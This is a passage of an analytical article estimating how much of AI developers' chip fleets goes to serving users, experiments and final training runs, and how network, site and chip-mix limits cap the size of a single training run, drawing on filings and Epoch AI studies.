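The accounts can also be used to check earlier estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. It added $2.7 billion for inference, because a reported gross margin of 40% meant that serving customers cost 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue. A leaked draft of the prospectus gave a total of $7.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), so Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion was only about 7% too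 low.

Combining the two sources also gives a rough figure for the second half of 2025. If inference cost $2.7 billion over the full year and $1.02 billion in the first half, then it accounted for $1.68 billion of the nearly $5 billion spent on compute in the second half, or 34%. Anthropic's serving share would then have fallen from 44% to 34% to 27% over three successive half-years, although the middle figure relies on a press report and a leak.

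Epoch AI also took figures from the share-sale documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on R&D compute in the first six months. Inference is probably such a small share of Z.ai's compute spending partly because it publishes the weights of many of its models, so other companies can run them on their own chips.

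The next table shows how much of the overstatement factor each inference share would account for if spending were proportional to the number of chips used. The factor is total compute divided by the compute left after inference. The Anthropic rows exclude free users.

| Developer and period | Inference share of compute spending | Factor from serving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 1.4 | Press reports of investor documents |
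| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at most 1.8 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | 40% | 1.7 | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at most 1.4 | Prospectus |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 21% | 1.3 | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 1.05 | Prospectus |

All of these factors are below 2. Serving users explains a fairly small part of the gap, though it is the most visible use of a developer's chips. The remaining compute still has to cover far more than final training runs, which Epoch AI finds to be a small fraction of R&D spending.

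The available estimates for Google are too inconsistent to give a serving share. SemiAnalysis estimates 40% for DeepMind's training and research, and Epoch AI's model allocates 17.5% to running Gemini for business customers. Together these make 57.5%, which exceeds the 46% that Epoch AI's model allocates to DeepMind for all purposes.

### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

Serving lowers the bound by the share of the fleet's peak capacity it occupies, measured in chip-hours weighted by each chip's H100e. Serving's share of spending can differ from this share because chip prices differ, and its share of the arithmetic actually performed can differ far more.

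Chips serving users can run far below their peak speed because generating text requires so much reading from memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read the model's weights, and it performs about two operations with each weight for each request. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each weight takes one byte, a single request uses 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Handling many requests together helps because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, but it would need about 300 requests at once to reach its peak. It also has to read the stored text of each request separately, which takes up much of the time when requests are long. Reading a user's prompt is more efficient because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, much as it does in training. Even while a chip is waiting for memory, it is unavailable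 for other work.

Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips, half for serving and half for training. The serving chips reach 10% utilisation and the training chips 40%. The company rented the serving chips at short notice for $3 an hour and pays $2 for the others. Serving then takes:

- 50% of chip-hours
- 60% of spending
- 20% of the arithmetic

A checker who subtracts the 20% will leave 80,000 chips for R&D instead of 50,000, and the upper bound will be 1.6 times as high as it needs to be. Subtracting the 60% is worse for an upper bound, because it leaves only 40,000 chips and a run that used all 50,000 could exceed it.

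Real prices vary by more than this, from the $1.95 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic at the end of 2024 to about $4.50 in Google's deal with SpaceX. Timing and contract length explain some of the difference, and so does the newer chips' larger memory, which isn't reflected in H100e. Outsiders don't know Anthropic's mix of chips, so they can't convert its spending shares into chip-hours precisely.

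In the third quarter of 2026, the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving users may overstate the share of its chips that served them. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity. If the price per chip-hour was double, that money bought only about a third of the chip-hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has, so much of the extra money probably went to serving users.

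### Inference outside the serving bill

Companies also differ in what they count as serving rather than R&D. Anthropic's serving share includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, while OpenAI's leaves them out. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also counts all the revenue from these sales, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% until 2026. OpenAI's 26% in 2024 and Anthropic's 27% in 2026 are close partly because of these accounting differences.

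Staff use is also hard to classify. Tom's Hardware's 66% for training and research includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude, even though this is inference on a finished model, much like a customer's use. The R&D share also includes research agents, which are models that write code, run experiments or search data with little supervision.

Single projects of this kind can be very cheap. Sacra describes one from September 2026 in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the list price for output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, the project would have cost $10,500, less than the company spent on compute every nine seconds that quarter. Everyday use by thousands of employees could add up to much more, and it is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers'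 coding-agent use, at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year of doubling at that rate would multiply it about 4,000 times, so the trend can't last long, but it could turn a negligible use of the fleet into a large one within a year.

Developers also use inference to make new models, by writing synthetic data and generating attempts for reinforcement learning. An inspector who could see only that a group of chips was running inference would therefore not know whether the chips were serving customers or helping to train the next model.

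Reclassifying costs can change the apparent share of compute that goes to serving users, even when the chips are used the same way. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, points out that Anthropic books model development as R&D even though models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. It calculates that counting half of R&D, a share it admits is arbitrary, as a cost of revenue would cut the gross margin for the first half of 2026 from about 85% to 55.5%. An investor might reasonably treat part of this spending as a cost of staying in business, but it still counts as R&D when bounding training compute.

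### Can serving chips move to training?

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that it allocates the pool to whatever use it considers most productive. If that is accurate, the 27% is a decision that Anthropic can revise. Its supply contracts don't prevent this. Many of them oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, which gives it a reason to keep the chips busy but not on any particular job.

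Customer contracts tie up relatively little capacity. Sacra reports that at the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, equal to about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay by usage. Anthropic could therefore turn away much of its business without breaking a purchase commitment, though some contracts may also promise a level of service. Competition is a stronger restraint, because customers who can't get answers will go elsewhere.

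Part of the serving capacity is harder to move to training, because Anthropic may not control the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If serving costs were proportional to revenue, serving these customers would use up to 13% of Anthropic's compute, close to Epoch AI's figure of roughly 10% for the end of 2025.

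A developer needs enough chips to serve users at its busiest hours, so some are lightly used at night and could do R&D work instead. If serving takes up 27% of a fleet at peak and average demand is 60% of the peak, the unused part averages 11% of the fleet. Using all of it would give R&D about 15% more chip-hours. Generating reinforcement-learning attempts or synthetic data would suit these gaps, since a developer can split the work into small pieces and stop whenever it needs to. A large pre-training run would not, because it needs the same chips for weeks. R&D also competes with paying customers for the quiet hours. Anthropic, for example, sells batch processing at a discount to customers who can wait for results.

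There is little public evidence of developers moving chips between research and serving, but what exists suggests that they move them towards serving users. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to do "a lot of unnatural things" to meet demand, including borrowing capacity from its research division. It also reports that Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026 while users complained of hitting their limits too quickly, and argues that a developer that takes chips from training risks falling behind on its next model. Anthropic has since relied on renting more compute. It expects its use of short-term compute "to continue to increase in the near term", according to the filing as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Altman's account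 shows that managers can move chips between research and serving, but not how many OpenAI moved or for how long. Neither company has disclosed whether the split changes between day and night or from season to season.

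## How much research compute goes to the final training run?

Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that those runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and its later study of two smaller Chinese developers found shares of 12% and 23%. Each share covers all of a developer's final runs in a year. A fleet-based bound is a ceiling on a single run, so the overstatement factor depends on the largest run's share, which was about 8% at OpenAI.

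### What comes before the final run

A full-size run is too expensive to use for testing ideas, so developers test them on small models first. In an ablation, they train the same small model several times, changing one thing each time, such as the mix of training text. In a scaling experiment, they train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model will perform. Developers discard the small models after both kinds of experiment.

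Developers also use compute to prepare for big runs. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, notes on a talk by the company's staff, says work on GPT-4.5 started about two years before its launch and included "de-risking", meaning smaller runs that tested whether the planned methods would work. The software company Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI could not have trained the model on the infrastructure it had used for GPT-4.

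Some R&D compute goes to training runs that fail. Hugging Face had to restart the 11-trillion-token run for its small language model SmolLM3 after about 1 trillion tokens, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the company's guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The guide contrasts the tidy experiments in published research with the bugs and sudden jumps in error of a real project. Developers also use R&D compute to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release.

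The most detailed public accounts of this work come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering.

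| Stage of Olmo 3 | All chip-hours | Final runs | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training (extra training on selected data) | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 91.8% |
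| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

The final runs took 18% of the chip-hours. Development took its smallest share in pre-training because the final runs there are so long, but pre-training experiments still used more than twice as many chip-hours as those runs. Mid-training experiments used 39 times as many chip-hours as final mid-training. Every stage adds settings for the team to test, and Morrison and colleagues expect development's share to rise further as developers add stages.

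These totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. The team generated it on AMD chips, whose hours are not comparable with Nvidia H100 hours, but electricity use allows a rough comparison. Generating the data took about 2.0 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than all the final runs together. Including it lowers the final runs' share to 16% of the electricity.

### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's final training runs and compared it with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

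GPT-4.5 was by far the largest of the runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips and the duration than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost from three ranges, each running from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate
- 90 to 165 days, probably beginning in May 2024 and ending in September
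- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour

The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $392 million. That is close to the $400 million for GPT-4.5 in a breakdown that the website AIgazine attributes to Epoch AI. The same breakdown has $80 million for all other released models and $4.5 billion for everything else, so the final runs come to $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D spending.

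GPT-4.5 could have cost anywhere from $130 million, if all three inputs are at the bottom of their ranges, to $1.2 billion, if all are at the top. Errors in independent inputs partly cancel out, so the likely range is narrower, at about $200 million to $750 million, or 4% to 15% of R&D spending. The R&D total also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over two years. If they were spread over four years, R&D spending would have been $7 billion, and the final runs would have been 7% of it. If they were not spread at all, R&D spending would have been $4 billion, and the final runs would have been 12% of it.

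The result also depends on which models are counted in which year. A company pays for training months before it releases a model, so Epoch AI compared spending in 2024 with models released up to the end of March 2025. This shift of one quarter adds GPT-4.5. Without the shift, the final runs would have fallen below 2% of R&D spending, even though OpenAI had trained its largest model in 2024.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the remaining $4.5 billion was divided among experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, guessed that 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to training runs, 20% to synthetic data and 4% to research experiments. Training runs would then make up 62% of the compute not used for serving users or monitoring models.

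Dean and Epoch AI disagree partly because Dean's training runs need not have led to a released model. But the runs in Dean's forecast also add up to less than 40%. They are a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months, which together come to 22% of what Dean's average fleet of 250,000 H100s could supply in a year. Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess. Epoch AI's estimate is better for released models because it starts from evidence about particular runs.

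Neither estimate rules out a large run that OpenAI never disclosed. An unreleased model that took a fifth of the remaining $4.5 billion would have cost $900 million, more than twice as much as GPT-4.5. The 8% is therefore the share that went to the largest known run. A bound based on the total chip fleet also covers undisclosed runs, and it could overstate their compute by less.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

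OpenAI in 2024 could have been an unusual case. A second test became possible in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their R&D compute spending in the listing documents. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compared that spending with the cost of the final training runs for their published models.

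| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $141 million | $216 million |
| Models released | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Final runs' share | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Both rows of dates use the same one-quarter shift as the OpenAI estimate. For most models, the researchers had an estimate of FLOP rather than of cost, so they converted it:

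cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed multiplied by utilisation and by 3,600 seconds is the useful arithmetic one chip does in an hour, so the first part of the formula gives chip-hours. The peak is 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. For MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the study used a peak of 1.513×10^15 FLOP/s.

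Utilisation ranges from 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, and the price of a chip from $1.50 to $3 an hour. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP would cost $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $56 million at 15% and $3. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn from ranges like these. In each simulation they applied the same utilisation and price to all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions. An error in either therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction, so adding up more models does little to reduce the error in the total.

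The study uses a lower utilisation range for reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference. The body gives 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The geometric midpoints differ about threefold, so the estimated cost of the same number of FLOP would too. The choice of range hardly matters for at least one model, MiniMax-M1. MiniMax put its reinforcement-learning run at 512 H800s for about three weeks, with a rental cost of $534,700, according to systems-analysis.ru. That is about $2.07 per chip-hour, well inside the study's price range, and 0.4% of the company's R&D compute spending.

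A single video model, Hailuo 02, affects MiniMax's share much more. Its median estimated cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu note that 12.2% is too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator. They find Hailuo 02's estimated cost plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. But revenue is weak evidence of training cost, since a popular model can be cheap to train.

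The spending totals may also be too low. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. The study gives almost the same amount for twelve months, which would leave nothing for the last quarter of 2024. If the study's total covers only nine months, the 22.6% is too high. An extra $30 million, for example, would reduce it to about 19%. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the study's total for the previous half-year. Spending may have risen more than fivefold, but a mismatch in the periods seems at least as likely. Z.ai's total also leaves out any hardware it owned, because its listing documents report only what it paid outside suppliers for R&D compute.

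These are all shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP would probably be higher. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs, after crashes and during debugging, so a dollar spent on them tends to buy fewer useful FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. Morrison and colleagues conclude that measuring in FLOP would widen the gap between final runs and total R&D. That gets the direction wrong, because inefficient experiments make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. The right share for a fleet-based bound is the share of chip-hours, because the bound counts idle chips at peak speed and the formula already accounts for the run's utilisation in a separate term.

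### The largest run and the sum of all runs

If a developer used all its R&D compute in a year on the final training runs of ten equally large models, each run would use 10% of that compute. The total compute of final runs therefore gives a maximum for the largest run but no minimum.

The Allen Institute's earlier models come close to this case. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 459 megawatt-hours for 813 development runs and 913 megawatt-hours for full training runs, so development took a third of the total. The Olmo 3 paper gives this share as about half, apparently because the earlier paper describes development as about 50% "of that of training". The full runs included six internal models that the institute never released, and the released models' share is 60%. The largest, OLMo 2 13B, used 230 megawatt-hours,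 or 17% of the total.

Olmo 3's largest final run produced the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Training the base model and then the Think model itself took 1.22 million chip-hours, or 15% of the total excluding synthetic data. Measured by electricity use, which is available for both Olmo generations, the run's share was 16%. The share used for development rose from a third to about four-fifths between the two generations, but the largest run's share hardly changed.

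The last column of the next table divides each developer's R&D compute by the compute of its largest final run, using spending, electricity or chip-hours, depending on which is available. It leaves out Olmo 3's synthetic data.

| Developer or model | Sum of final runs | Largest known final run | R&D divided by largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 8% (GPT-4.5) | 12.5 |
| MiniMax, 2025 models | 22.6% | 9–13% (Hailuo 02) | 8–11 |
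| Z.ai, 2024–25 models | 12.3% | at most 12.3% | at least 8 |
| OLMo to OLMo 2 | 60% | 17% (OLMo 2 13B) | 6 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 15% (32B Think) | 7 |
| SmolLM3 | at most 67% | at most 67% | at least 1.5 |

MiniMax's range comes from two figures that do not quite match. Hailuo 02's median cost of $18 million is 13% of R&D spending, but Denain and Wu also say the model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, which would make it 9% of R&D spending. The SmolLM3 figures are from *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, which reports that ablations and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run used. The share for such a small project is probably high because it counts only the experiments for one model, whereas a company's R&D total also covers research for future models.

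OpenAI's ratio of 12.5 covers a full year, so it already includes the time term of the overstatement factor, T/t, and part of the chip term, N/n. At $2.12 an hour, $5 billion would rent about 270,000 H100s for all of 2024. GPT-4.5 used about 63,000 chips for a third of the year, so the 12.5 splits into roughly 4.2 for chips and 3 for time. Multiplying the 12.5 by T/t would count the run's duration twice.

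### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the leaders should be able to use less compute on experiments, because it can read their papers, hear rumours about their methods, study how their models behave, or train on text their models have written (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs.

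MiniMax seems to fit, since its share is 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Anthropic has also accused it of distilling Claude on a large scale, using more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which may mean that Z.ai also learned from other companies' models. Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5 could have picked that up from text on the web.

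Three data points are too few to settle the question, and MiniMax fits the theory largely because of Hailuo 02, whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. Without that model, MiniMax looks like Z.ai. The Allen Institute's models are also far smaller than OpenAI's, yet development took 82% of Olmo 3's chip-hours. However, a non-profit that does research partly to publish it may want more experiments than a company copying a known recipe.

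The theory could also be true without showing up in these shares, because a follower that saves compute by skipping some experiments can spend it on experiments of its own or on a bigger final run. An outside checker should not assume that other companies' past shares set a limit, because a company that already knows what works could put most of its R&D chips into one run.

### When the newest model is not the largest run

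A developer's R&D compute spending can rise while the training compute of its flagship model falls. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened at OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, while GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training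 by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 cost.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the experimental compute. Post-training needs specially prepared data and tasks, as well as many trials, each of which takes more compute on a larger model. Competitors were also putting pressure on OpenAI to release something soon, and Anthropic's models were better at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The experiments that made this cheaper final run possible were part of its growing R&D spending.

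If GPT-5's final run cost less than the estimated $400 million for GPT-4.5, it was under 4.4% of the projected $9 billion in R&D spending. R&D spending would then be more than 22 times the cost of the final run, compared with 12.5 times for GPT-4.5. This comparison assumes that the price of compute didn't change much, and it uses a projection for the year's spending. It also shows why a developer's best model is a poor guide to the size of its largest run. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest runs grew much faster.

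Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, the compute used for reasoning post-training was growing about tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further growth would then require a similar increase in the compute of the whole run. OpenAI was also adding many chips. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of good training data or reinforcement-learning tasks prevented this.

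There is still no public estimate to check this against. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, but none of the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* on 18 November estimates the final-run compute of a 2026 model. In mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from 2025. Yet according to its latest figures, total compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Either final runs have become a much smaller part of that spending, or the developers have done larger runs that outsiders have not yet been able to measure.

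## How many chips can train one model together?

Network limits would start to slow a three-month training run at roughly 3 million Nvidia H100s, according to a 2024 model of how data moves between chips. Anthropic's largest campus held about a seventh of that number at the end of 2025, so the location of the chips was a tighter limit than the network. The location limit is also easier to relax, because developers can link their sites, have them exchange data less often, or move part of the work to chips elsewhere.

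### What the chips send each other

In each training step, the chips process one batch of text and adjust the model's parameters before starting the next batch. The full set of calculated changes is called the gradient. When thousands of chips share the work, no single chip has the whole gradient, so they have to exchange results at every step.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe four ways of dividing the work:

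- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. At the end of the step, the groups add their gradients together.
- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the network. The chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can begin.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group a few consecutive layers. A group passes its output for every token on to the next group.
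- Expert parallelism suits sparse models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. It stores different sets of parameters, called experts, on different chips and sends each token to the right one.

The first three differ greatly in how much data they send. P is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of layer blocks, w is how many numbers represent one token between blocks, and k is the number of parts. The last column of the table shows the results of the paper's formulas for a model with 121 billion parameters in 100 blocks, a width w of 12,288 and a batch of 4 million tokens, divided into eight parts.

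| Method | Numbers sent per step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2P(k − 1) | 1.7 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | 4Lbw(k − 1) | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2bw(k − 1) | 0.7 trillion |

Tensor parallelism requires about 80 times as much communication as data parallelism here, and the communication happens throughout each training step rather than at the end. Developers therefore use it only among chips with very fast connections, usually in the same server or rack, and use the other methods over longer distances.

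Pipeline parallelism sends the least data but leaves chips idle, because the last group can't start until the first piece of the batch has passed through all the others. With k groups and a batch cut into m pieces, each group is idle for (k − 1)/(k − 1 + m) of the time. With eight groups, that is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64. Newer schedules can remove the idle time almost entirely, but they also need many pieces, and each piece has to be big enough to keep a chip busy. At large scale, combining all the methods sends less data than relying on any one of them.

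### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Adding chips speeds up a step only if the batch contains enough work to share. Developers can enlarge the batch, which makes the gradient more accurate, but the benefit fades beyond what researchers call the critical batch size. In a common approximation, the progress from one step is

maximum progress ÷ (1 + c/b),

where c is the critical batch size. A batch of size c achieves half the maximum and a batch four times as large achieves 80%. Four times as many chips then buy only 1.6 times as much progress per step.

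Bigger runs can use bigger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than compute. A run with 100 times the compute needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so it would be only 2.2 times as large for this run. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it grows faster, close to the cube root, which would make it 4.6 times as large. Under either rule, each chip gets a much smaller piece of work per step. Small pieces are inefficient because, to stay busy, an H100 has to do about 300 multiplications for every byte it reads from memory. At 8-bit precision, that requires multiplying grids of numbers about 900 on a side.

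Latency is the other obstacle. Every calculation and every message takes a minimum time, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one multiplication and the exchange that follows it take at least about 0.009 milliseconds. A multiplication in a present-day run takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, so latency hardly matters yet. But layers and training steps have to run one after another, so if the work in each step keeps shrinking, these minimum times will eventually limit the speed of the run.

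### When does the network start to slow a run?

To find out when these limits would start to constrain training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries the possible ways of dividing a run among a given number of chips and picks the fastest. They reduced the model to the large multiplications that make up most of the computation, and assumed three months of training with 20 tokens per parameter. Their simplified formulas use a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layer blocks. The simulated H100s never fail and sit in servers of eight, with faster links within servers than between them.

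The researchers looked for the training run size at which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, this threshold is about 2×10^28 FLOP if the model is dense (every token uses every parameter) and about 7×10^28 FLOP if it is sparse. The paper's summary rounds the threshold down to 10^28 FLOP. The older A100 has a slightly higher threshold for dense models, 3×10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia increased the speed of the chips more than the speed of the links between servers.

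At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, a run of 10^28 FLOP in 90 days would take

10^28 ÷ (9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 3.2 million chips.

That is nearly twice the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the largest estimate for any AI laboratory. Google as a whole had slightly more than the required number in operation, about 3.42 million, but shared them among cloud customers, its other products and DeepMind. Reaching the unrounded threshold of 2×10^28 FLOP would take 6.5 million H100s, more than Google owned.

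Adding chips becomes less efficient past the threshold, but a developer willing to waste some of the chips' speed could still add more. If bandwidth is the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips still raises the total speed by about 60% to 70%. Only latency sets an absolute limit. With 100 blocks and two multiplications per block in each direction, a step involves 400 multiplications of at least 9 microseconds each, so it can't take less than 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. That takes about 2×10^31 FLOP, and no number of extra chips would make a larger run possible in the same time. Reaching that limit would take 2.6 billion H100s at full speed, so latency doesn't tighten a fleet-based bound today.

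All these figures depend heavily on the batch size. In the simplified model, the threshold rises with the square of the batch size and falls in proportion to the language model's sparsity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a maximum batch of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek v3, a sparse language model, almost 16 times the 4 million in the formulas. A batch that large would raise the threshold about 250-fold for a dense model, or about 14-fold for one as sparse as DeepSeek v3. With the cube-root rule for batch growth, the full simulation puts the threshold at 3×10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. The 10^28 figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

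Hardware failures could become a problem sooner. The Google paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates runs in which each chip fails once a year on average. A cluster of 150,000 chips then has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. Even if an ordinary run can drop the affected chips and continue, it needs time to reorganise after every failure. In the simulations, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time with 150,000 chips, 58% with 1.2 million and 40% with 2.4 million. Doubling the cluster from 1.2 to 2.4 million chips would therefore add only 38% more useful work. The researchers describe their failure rate as aggressive, so real clusters may do better.

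### Where the chips are

No developer had 3 million chips in one place at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has estimates for the largest sites of two developers.

| End of 2025 | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|
| All chips (H100e) | 1.19 million | 635,000 |
| Largest campus | 470,000 (Indiana) | 278,000 (Colossus 2) |
| All chips ÷ largest campus | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Two largest campuses | 670,000 | 554,000 |
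| All chips ÷ two largest campuses | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Each developer could use at most about two-fifths of its chips in a run kept on one campus. The Indiana campus could do about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak speed. That is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, but a seventh of the amount at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the network to become a problem.

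The SpaceXAI figures are fairly reliable because the company has published chip counts for both its campuses near Memphis. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was also running by the end of the year. The Anthropic figures are less certain, partly because the second campus, in Mississippi, may not serve Anthropic alone. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the Indiana campus at only about 300,000 H100e. If that was right, Anthropic's total was four times that of its largest campus.

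Epoch AI considers OpenAI's chips less concentrated in Stargate, the company's main data centre programme, than Anthropic's are at its Amazon campuses. Meta's largest known cluster at the end of 2024, with 100,000 H100s, was about 15% of its fleet.

These ratios are minimum values of N/n for a run on one site, and they overlap with the factors for serving users and running experiments. If Anthropic used 60% of its chips for other purposes, the site limit would not make its largest run any smaller. The limit matters mainly for estimating how large a run Anthropic could have done.

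### Chips that don't mix

Even on a single enormous campus, a developer with several kinds of chip couldn't easily use them all in one run. Chips from different manufacturers need different software and have their own high-speed links, and they may round numbers differently. They also work at different speeds, so a run that synchronises at every step is limited to the speed of the slowest chips. Douillard (2026), announcing Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* method, writes that training a leading model has traditionally needed identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation.

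Anthropic has the most varied fleet. If Trainium2 chips drew about half of its power at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI assumes, they provided roughly 540,000 H100e, and Nvidia chips and TPUs together provided about 650,000 more. The largest group of matching chips was probably only about half of the fleet. Google's fleet is about three-quarters TPUs. Meta's own chips were about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD, not counting its custom chips, so leaving out the AMD chips would exclude a much smaller share of its compute.

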